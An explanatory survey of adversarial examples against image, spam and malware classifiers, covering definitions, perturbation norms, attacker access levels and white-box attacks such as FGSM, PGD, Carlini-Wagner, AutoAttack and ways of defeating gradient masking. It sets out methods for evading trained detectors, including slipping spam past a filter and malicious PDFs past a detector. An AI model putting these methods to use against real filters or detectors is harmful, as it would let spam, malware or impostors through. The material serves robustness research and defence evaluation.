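# Adversarial examples in deep learning: how widespread they are, and what white-box and black-box attackers can do

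## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Photographs are the best-known case. An attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern to a picture of a dog, and an image classifier that had identified the dog correctly labels it an ostrich, while a person can hardly tell the two pictures apart. Similar inputs exist for text, sound and computer files. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies making such inputs as an evasion attack, which targets a finished model, and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training.

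### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, have 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Pictures in ImageNet, another standard set, are larger, with 150,528 numbers at the input size many models use. The classifier uses layers of arithmetic to turn these numbers into a probability for each class. Its parameters, often millions of them, determine the results of that arithmetic.

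Training sets the parameters using a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases slightly. Training repeatedly uses these slopes to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls.

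An attacker can adapt the same calculation by holding the parameters fixed and taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives one slope for every number in the picture, and the sign of each slope shows which way to nudge that number to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, the routine already used in training, computes these slopes efficiently. The paper's fast gradient sign method nudges every number by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The effects of these nudges add up, whereas those of random nudges mostly cancel out.

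### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to an input x, and y for the correct label. Start from an input that the model has right, so that f(x) = y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

That is the untargeted version, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and needs f(x′) = t. The targeted goal is harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success but not vice versa.

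The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Two norms are the most common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the picture can also change by up to 8. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

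L∞ and L2 can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move by 8 steps, the L∞ size is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the L2 size is about 1.74. If only one value changes, from 120 to 248, the L2 size is about 0.50, but the L∞ size is 16 times the 8/255 limit. An L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows a faint change across the whole picture but not a large change to a single value, while an L2 limit of 0.5 does roughly the opposite. Less common choices include L0, which counts the changed pixels, and L1, which adds up the absolute changes.

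Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a much smaller budget than 8/255. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier has no reason to react to changes below that precision. Their best-known demonstration used a budget about the size of that smallest step. The later figure of 8/255 is a convention with no similar justification. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call it the most common case for CIFAR-10 in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

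### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two percentages appear throughout the literature. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves their goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack on those 950 makes the model mislabel 570 of them. The attack success rate is 570/950, or 60%, and the robust accuracy is 380/1,000, or 38%.

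Strictly, robust accuracy should count only the images for which no successful change exists within the budget. The space of allowed changes is too large to search, so researchers instead run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues note, a stronger attack may still turn up, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. The gap can be large. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers had together shown to be weaker than first reported.

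An ordinary network's measured robust accuracy is usually close to zero, so it can't be much of an overestimate. Salvatore and colleagues tested one that labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

The main way to raise that figure is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used it to reach 74% on CIFAR-10, a record at the time, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is close to 100%.

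### From spam filters to deep networks

The phenomenon is older than its name. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming gave a talk at a spam conference at MIT about beating his own filter, POPFile, which learned from a user's mail which words mark a message as spam. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, later summarised the two attacks he had tried. Padding a spam message with random words was close to useless: 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The other attack used feedback. A hidden remote image in each message showed whether it had reached the reader, and a second learning filter was trained on the words in the messages that had. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would carry a spam message past the filter. He considered the attack impractical, since turning off remote images defeats it. (He called all this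 "poisoning", though in NIST's vocabulary slipping a message past a trained filter is evasion.)

Academic work began in the same year. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) credit Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, with showing that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past linear classifiers while leaving the text readable. These classifiers score a message by adding up weights for its words. Biggio and Roli wrote partly to correct the belief that the subject started in 2014 with image networks.

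These early attacks lacked a general recipe for models more complicated than a weighted sum. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) supplied one in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They targeted classifiers that gave each input a score, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". Their attack used the gradient of that score to lower it while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. An input altered this way already essentially fits the modern definition of an adversarial example. On handwritten digits, the attack turned a "3" into an image that the classifier took for a "7", though the image only weakly resembled one.

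The more serious test used a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add content. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Small neural networks resisted the attack much better at first, because their score was nearly flat over large regions and the gradient gave the search no direction. But many more malicious files got past the networks when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files.

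Deep networks came next, and with them the name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a class of their choosing. For an image x and a wrong label l, they set out to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. Solving this problem exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they replaced the requirement that the network output label l with a penalty. They used a standard optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is small when the network favours l, and searched over the constant c for a solution that produced label l.

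The method worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. For AlexNet, the image classifier that had set off the deep-learning boom a year earlier, they published a set of randomly chosen photographs that the network labelled "ostrich" after small changes to their pixel values. The changes averaged 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

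They also compared adversarial changes with random noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The attack therefore exploits rare harmful directions, which an optimiser finds every time but random noise seldom hits, rather than a general weakness to noise.

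The group was most surprised that the examples also worked on other networks. Images computed against one network fooled others with a different number of layers or different training settings in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair. Some even fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, although the effect was weaker. An accident of one training run could not explain this. It also meant that an attacker might not need access to the model under attack.

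### Why a small norm is only a stand-in

The definition is meant to capture inputs that a model gets wrong after a change that leaves the true label the same, but the formula does not include the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds it through an oracle O, an ideal labeller that always returns the true label (in practice, a panel of people). In its broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any input x′ constructed so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Nobody can compute O, so researchers instead require the perturbation to have a small norm and assume that this keeps the true label fixed.

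That assumption fails in both directions. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Conversely, Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. They also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size leaves the bird clearly visible.

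A model can therefore fail by being too stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes the familiar kind of adversarial example, where the model's answer changes but the true label doesn't, from an "invariance-based" kind, where the reverse happens. Tramèr and colleagues made invariance-based examples by hand from images of digits. With an L∞ budget of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, their changes led people to name a different digit in 88% of cases. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within that budget. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-made images, because it kept its original answer even when the true digit had changed.

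The problem shrinks but does not disappear at the sizes people use for colour photographs, such as 8/255, which is far smaller than a budget of 0.4. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network at 8/255 and estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fitted their original label. Human accuracy on such data would then level off near 90%, so a perfect score is the wrong target for a model. The study was small, and the images came from attacks on an adversarially trained network. Earlier work had found attacks on such networks more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. A few invalid images make very little difference to the result for an undefended network whose accuracy drops to 0%.

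Several papers have looked for a better measure of distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tests several measures against people's judgements of when a change becomes just noticeable, and none matches well. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) has a person judge similarity directly during the search. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a learned distance, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements. These approaches may well be improvements, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels, then giving each new input the label of its nearest known neighbour would solve the whole classification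 task.

### What real attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues took the argument further and asked why an attacker would stay within a norm budget. They returned to a broad definition, in which an adversarial example is any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and sorted attackers by what they are free to change.

| Class of allowed change | What the attacker may do | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
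| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input so that no person can detect the change | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input in any way, as long as its content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks or sounds real to a person | Walking past a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
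| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Under the standard rules of the defence literature, which Gilmer and colleagues found in well over fifty papers, the attacker gets a randomly drawn input and may change it by up to ε in some norm. These rules most closely match the first row of the table, the only row for which they could find no convincing real case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture oddly, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer writes the message from scratch and has no original to stay close to. The much-cited attack on a stop sign also seems strange, since someone who wants a car to miss the sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

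They objected to security claims, and they accepted that there can be other reasons to study small perturbations. The convention was still in use eight years later, when Salvatore and colleagues measured robust accuracy with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

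## What do "white-box" and "black-box" assume about the attacker?

A security test has to specify what the attacker knows about the model under attack (the target), as well as how much they may change an input (the perturbation budget). In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and has to work from the target's outputs, a similar model of their own (a surrogate), or both.

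### Six levels of access

"Black-box" covers very different situations. Suppose someone submits a photograph to a classifier with 1,000 classes. One service might return all 1,000 probabilities, another only the top three (husky 0.62, malamute 0.30, wolf 0.05), and another just the word "husky". The last four situations in the table come from Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label for surveys in computer security.)

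| The attacker has | What it gives them | A real situation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Exact gradients and unlimited outputs | A product built on a classifier that anyone can download, such as those distributed with the PyTorch software library |
| Architecture only | The layout of the layers, enough to train a similar network | OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020: the company published the layer sizes but not the parameters |
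| All confidence scores | A probability for every class | A model on the attacker's own computer, inside an encrypted enclave that hides the parameters |
| Top-k scores | Probabilities for the k likeliest classes | Clarifai's image-recognition service, which returns scores for at most 200 classes |
| Label only | The answer and nothing else | A face-recognition check that returns "match" or "no match" |
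| No queries | No feedback before the real attempt | A malware author who cannot try files on the victim's scanner |

Architecture fits awkwardly in this list, because an attacker can know it whether or not they can query the model. The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. The owner of the enclave computer can query it all day, while an online service may charge for each query, limit the rate or detect a suspicious pattern. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises researchers to state the query and computing budgets behind any black-box result.

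### What else an attacker may know

Attackers without the target model's parameters often train a surrogate model, so it matters what data they have. Suya and colleagues distinguish the quantity of that data from its quality, meaning how much it overlaps with the target's training data. The overlap is complete if the developers used a public dataset, and there may be none if they used a private one. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier might have all of ImageNet, which is plenty of data but the wrong kind. For an attack on a face-recognition system, the attacker might have pictures taken in exactly the right conditions but too few to train on.

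Public pretrained models complicate this, because an attacker who downloads one needs no data but still benefits from the data its makers used to train it. Suya and colleagues count such an attacker as having no data of their own, but grade data quality by the downloaded model's training set.

Attackers may also know the training procedure, such as the loss function or the full code. They may know only that a defence exists, or they may also know which method it uses or its exact settings. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

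### Where "grey-box" comes in

In the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, NIST defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training). Black-box attackers have minimal knowledge or none, though they may be able to query the model. Grey-box attackers fall in between. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data.

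Those two attackers have little in common, since only the one with the parameters can compute the target's gradients. Most researchers would call that attacker white-box. NIST does too in the same document's section on white-box evasion, where the attacker needs only the architecture and parameters. The glossary doesn't define any of the three terms.

An online textbook from eCampusOntario uses "gray box" even more loosely, to mean partial knowledge of the dataset, its distribution or some of the system's settings. That definition could cover almost any attacker. The textbook also rules out targeted black-box attacks, although Suya and colleagues ran several.

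"Black-box" can cover an equally wide range of attackers. In *SoK*, another survey, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) broke down the attackers in a well-known paper on adversarial training by Madry and colleagues. One of that paper's "black-box" attackers made adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the target. By Fenaux and Kerschbaum's count, this attacker had the exact architecture, the training data, the original training procedure and full knowledge of the defence, and lacked only the parameters.

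### What 164 attacks assume

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each response reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. These assumptions give 24 possible combinations, and half of those contained none of the attacks.

Transfer attacks were the most common, in which the attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate model and sends it to the target without querying it beforehand. Most of these attacks assumed a pretrained surrogate whose training data closely matched the target's. No attack assumed that the attacker had plentiful data that matched the target's only partly or not at all, even though Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Only one attack was designed for top-k scores, which many commercial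 services return.

Some black-box attackers see only the model's scores for its top k classes. This is enough for an untargeted attack, because the correct class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the class the attacker wants may not be on the list, which leaves no score to guide the search. The NES attack avoids this problem by starting from a picture of the wanted class and moving towards the original photograph while keeping that class on the list.

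Suya and colleagues made the same adaptation to Square Attack, one of the best attacks when the attacker sees all the scores. They allowed 100,000 queries and revealed only the top score. Their version clearly beat NES and succeeded more than 30% of the time, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, outperformed it at most query counts.

That ranking can't hold for the best possible attackers. Anyone who receives the top score also receives the label, so they can ignore the score and run SignFlip. Known attacks that use the score can still be weaker, because nobody has yet worked out how to use it well. The weakness of published top-k attacks is therefore no evidence that returning top-k scores is safer than returning labels. Top-k attacks can probably be improved a lot, since at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with all the scores almost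 always succeeded.

Unequal assumptions can also make a new attack look better than it is. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF compared that attack, which used four surrogate models, with Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest way, first trying examples made on the surrogates and then running Square Attack only on the images where those failed.

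| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

Comparisons of attacks also make a hidden assumption about how much computing time the attacker has. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, typically 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues used 40 steps as the baseline for targeted attacks, then ran them for longer on 100 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The success rate of MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than a slower attack needed for 40 steps. MIDI-FGSM also overtook another attack that had done slightly better for the same number of steps, because it ran nearly twice as fast.

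A real attacker would find it hard to know when to stop. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the surrogates' loss kept increasing.

The best attack also depends on which resource is scarce. Among label-only attacks, one based on Bayesian optimisation (which builds a statistical model to choose each query) did best when queries were limited, while a simpler search called RayS did best when computing time was limited. Some tests are too easy to show which attack is better. In an untargeted test where the attacker could see all the scores, Square Attack fooled the target on about 35% of images with its first random guess.

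### Which information matters most

Fenaux and Kerschbaum formally define what it means for an attacker to have "more information". In their ordering, information A dominates information B if B is part of A or if an attacker can efficiently work out B from A. Parameters dominate scores, because anyone with the parameters can run the model. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Parameters also dominate the exact architecture, which in turn dominates a list of possible architectures. Scores and architecture are not comparable, since neither reveals the other. They define separate orderings for data, training and defence.

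The ordering doesn't show how much each kind of information helps an attacker. To estimate that, Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers, narrowed them to 20, and compared published results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The table gives error rates under attack for undefended models, including images that the model misclassified even before the attack.

| The attacker has | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
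|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 96–100% | 99.96% |
| Scores | 98.5% | 100% |
| Labels | 99.5% | No result |
| No queries, but the training data and details of the training procedure | 72–93% | 92.6% |
| No queries, and only unrelated data | No usable result | 47.2% |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that knowing the training data and training procedure barely helps an attacker who has the model's parameters, but is crucial for transfer attacks. This makes sense, since a transfer attack needs a surrogate model that can stand in for the target. But the evidence is thin. The 47.2% comes from one attack on a custom model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call that result unreliable. Perturbation limits also differed between papers. One ImageNet attack could change every colour value by up to 10/256, another could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely, and a third had no stated limit.

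The comparison is even harder for defended models. On CIFAR-10, two white-box attacks produced average error rates of about 42%. A transfer attack using the training data averaged 42.5% across five defended models. (Fenaux and Kerschbaum print 47.52%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) These averages cover different sets of models. On the model trained by Madry and colleagues, the transfer attack produced an error rate of only 21.6%, compared with 12.9% on unaltered images. The attacker had no information about a defence in any of the 83 papers.

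### Should a test assume full access?

The main argument for testing defences against white-box attackers comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military communications, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its whole design, as long as the key stays secret. Designs leak, and replacing one is harder than changing a key. For adversarial examples, this principle means testing a defence against an attacker who has the model and knows exactly how the defence works.

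A classifier has no real equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its parameters come closest, but changing them means retraining, and the new model may still misclassify the old adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found examples that caused errors in separately trained networks.

Testing a defence against an attacker with full access also gives a more general result. If the defence withstands the best possible attacker who has the model's parameters, it withstands any attacker with less access. A defence that withstands weaker attackers may still fail against stronger ones, and defences tested against weaker attackers have a poor record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner found that many methods for detecting adversarial examples failed even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use. With attacks tailored to each method, they broke all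 of them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

One objection to assuming full access is that it is unrealistic and that defending against it lowers accuracy. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that companies usually guard their parameters closely and can limit queries. Attackers in recorded cases have also tended to use simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring an image. The defended CIFAR-10 models in the 2025 paper averaged 87.72% accuracy on unaltered images, against 94.02% for the undefended ones. A company that faces only weak attackers may reasonably choose a defence that sacrifices less accuracy for a particular product,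 but this doesn't justify calling the model itself robust.

Eykholt raised a different objection in a talk at Stony Brook University, concluding that white-box evaluation may be the wrong approach. Many defences designed against white-box attackers fail against black-box ones, because they only make adversarial examples harder to find. But an attacker with the parameters can also run any black-box attack, so these failures are better evidence that the white-box tests were too weak. Gradient masking usually has this result, because the model's gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

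Secrecy does have some value, and Fenaux and colleagues measured it for one small secret: whether the target has a defence at all. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that attackers generally did better when the surrogate matched the target, defended against defended and undefended against undefended. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the average error rates were:

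| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to reveal which model it uses, the defended model is the better option. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender can use the undefended model at random 21.53% of the time. The attacker then can't be sure of choosing a matching surrogate, and the expected error rate falls by 0.34 percentage points to 36.07%. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, secrecy made no difference in seven and lowered the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the other eleven.

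The assumption that the attacker was ignorant distorted the test results far more. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, and the best such attack raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 percentage points. The best attack using a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points.

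## How does an attacker who has the model find adversarial examples?

The main white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They differ in how many steps they take, which loss they optimize, and whether they set a maximum size for the change to the input or look for the smallest change that succeeds.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived their one-step attack from the simplest kind of classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs,

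s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and picks one class if s is positive and the other if it is negative. Changing input i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that ηᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). The score then rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

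Suppose the input is a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one number can shift the score by only about 0.00003, but changing all of them can shift it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314, or about 4.7. If the attacker picked the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314, or about 0.012. Choosing the signs according to the weights therefore makes the attack about 388 times as strong. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a shift of 4.7 can take the classifier from 91% confidence in one class to 91% confidence in the other. A shift of 0.012 would change that 91% by about a tenth of a percentage point.

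How far the score moves depends heavily on the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 inputs, so with weights of the same size, the same budget moves the score by about 0.1.

A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but close to any given picture its loss behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

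x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss and ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the input. (Whether this near-linearity also explains why adversarial examples exist is a separate and disputed question.)

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. They considered this large budget fair because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper. The alterations raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

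Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran FGSM on more modern networks at 8/255. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, fell from 97.28% to 22.58% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of ResNet-56, an older design, fell from 94.37% to 50.72%, and was still 20.9% when the budget was eight times larger. The remaining accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, since ordinary networks usually score close to 0% against stronger attacks. FGSM takes one large step using the gradient at the original picture, and that gradient becomes unreliable farther away.

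### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, it works like this:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction of its gradient's sign.
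4. Return any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often tens or hundreds of times.

In symbols, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size. Take a colour value that starts at 120, so that it must stay between 112 and 128. A random start might put it at 123. If raising it increases the loss, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. The other values have changed by then too, and the slope may now point the other way, in which case the value drops back to 126. FGSM can't make corrections like this.

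For an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it exceeds the budget. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, although a better solution exists elsewhere within the budget. The attacker therefore runs it again from new random starting points and keeps any success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that at least ten starting points work well. They also recommend doubling the number of steps to check that this doesn't produce more adversarial examples. At 8/255, attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, though in some cases researchers have needed as many as a million. Few real attackers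 could afford 100 steps but not 1,000, so a defence gains little from surviving a short attack. (Variants of PGD with momentum, which average past gradients, are mainly useful for fooling other models.)

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016 looks for the smallest change that works, as Szegedy and colleagues had done with L-BFGS. In its L2 version, for a wanted class t, it minimises

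‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x + δ) − zₜ(x + δ), −κ ).

Here δ is the change to the picture, and the z values are logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities. The difference inside the brackets is the gap between the wanted class's logit and the highest other logit. If the logits are 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 1 for ship, and the attacker wants "dog", the gap is 3. Once "dog" leads by κ, which is often zero, a wider lead brings no benefit, and the attack mainly shrinks the change.

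The attack uses logits because a very confident network gives probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the usual loss almost disappears. If the constant c is too small, the attack barely changes the picture and fails, and if c is too large, it changes the picture more than it needs to. As Tramèr and colleagues describe, the attack finds a good value of c by binary search, repeatedly halving the range it considers.

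The result for each picture is the L2 size of the smallest successful change the attack found, so a single run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. If the sizes for three pictures are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the model withstands the attack on one of them at a budget of 0.5 and on two at a budget of 0.3. PGD would need a separate run for each budget.

### AutoAttack

Both attacks have settings, and bad settings can make a weak model look robust. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to give researchers a strong test with nothing to tune. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists its four components:

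- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-T makes the same kind of search towards particular wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of gaps between logits, so a network can't weaken the attack just by multiplying all its logits by a large number.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that takes the picture across the boundary between two classes.
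- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's confidence scores but not its gradients.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a model gets all 100 test pictures right, one attack fools it on 40 of them, and another fools it on 35, 20 of which the first attack also fooled it on. The model's robust accuracy is then 45%, although neither attack alone would bring it below 60%.

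A fixed set of attacks also makes results comparable. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on the models it lists. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that AutoAttack's attacks are varied and that one of them, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to make a model look more robust than it is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* provides some independent support for AutoAttack's figures, reporting that a different attack, BETA, performed about equally well on leading RobustBench models.

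A fixed test is limited because it was not designed for new defences. RobustBench therefore excludes some kinds of defence that mainly obstruct gradient-based attacks, and its maintainers accept stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations to supplement the standard test.

### When the gradients mislead

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which came with evidence of robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the budget in each original paper.

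Some of these defences had gradients that were missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Values of 114 and 115 both become 112, so a small change like this has no effect and the gradient is zero. Because the rounded picture still looks much like the original, the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the network's output and ignore it when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually still works. Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

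Other defences changed the picture or the network at random each time, so a gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. A few defences cleaned up the picture with a long optimisation loop, and gradients calculated back through its many steps became tiny or enormous. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues searched only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

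The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Its underlying idea offered no protection in theory, but flaws in the practical version hindered the attack. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and the other kept 15% at about half that.

### Attacks designed for one defence

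By 2020, almost every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and close to none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences that year, most of which were no more robust than an ordinary baseline model. The researchers behind twelve of the defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those behind the other didn't reply.

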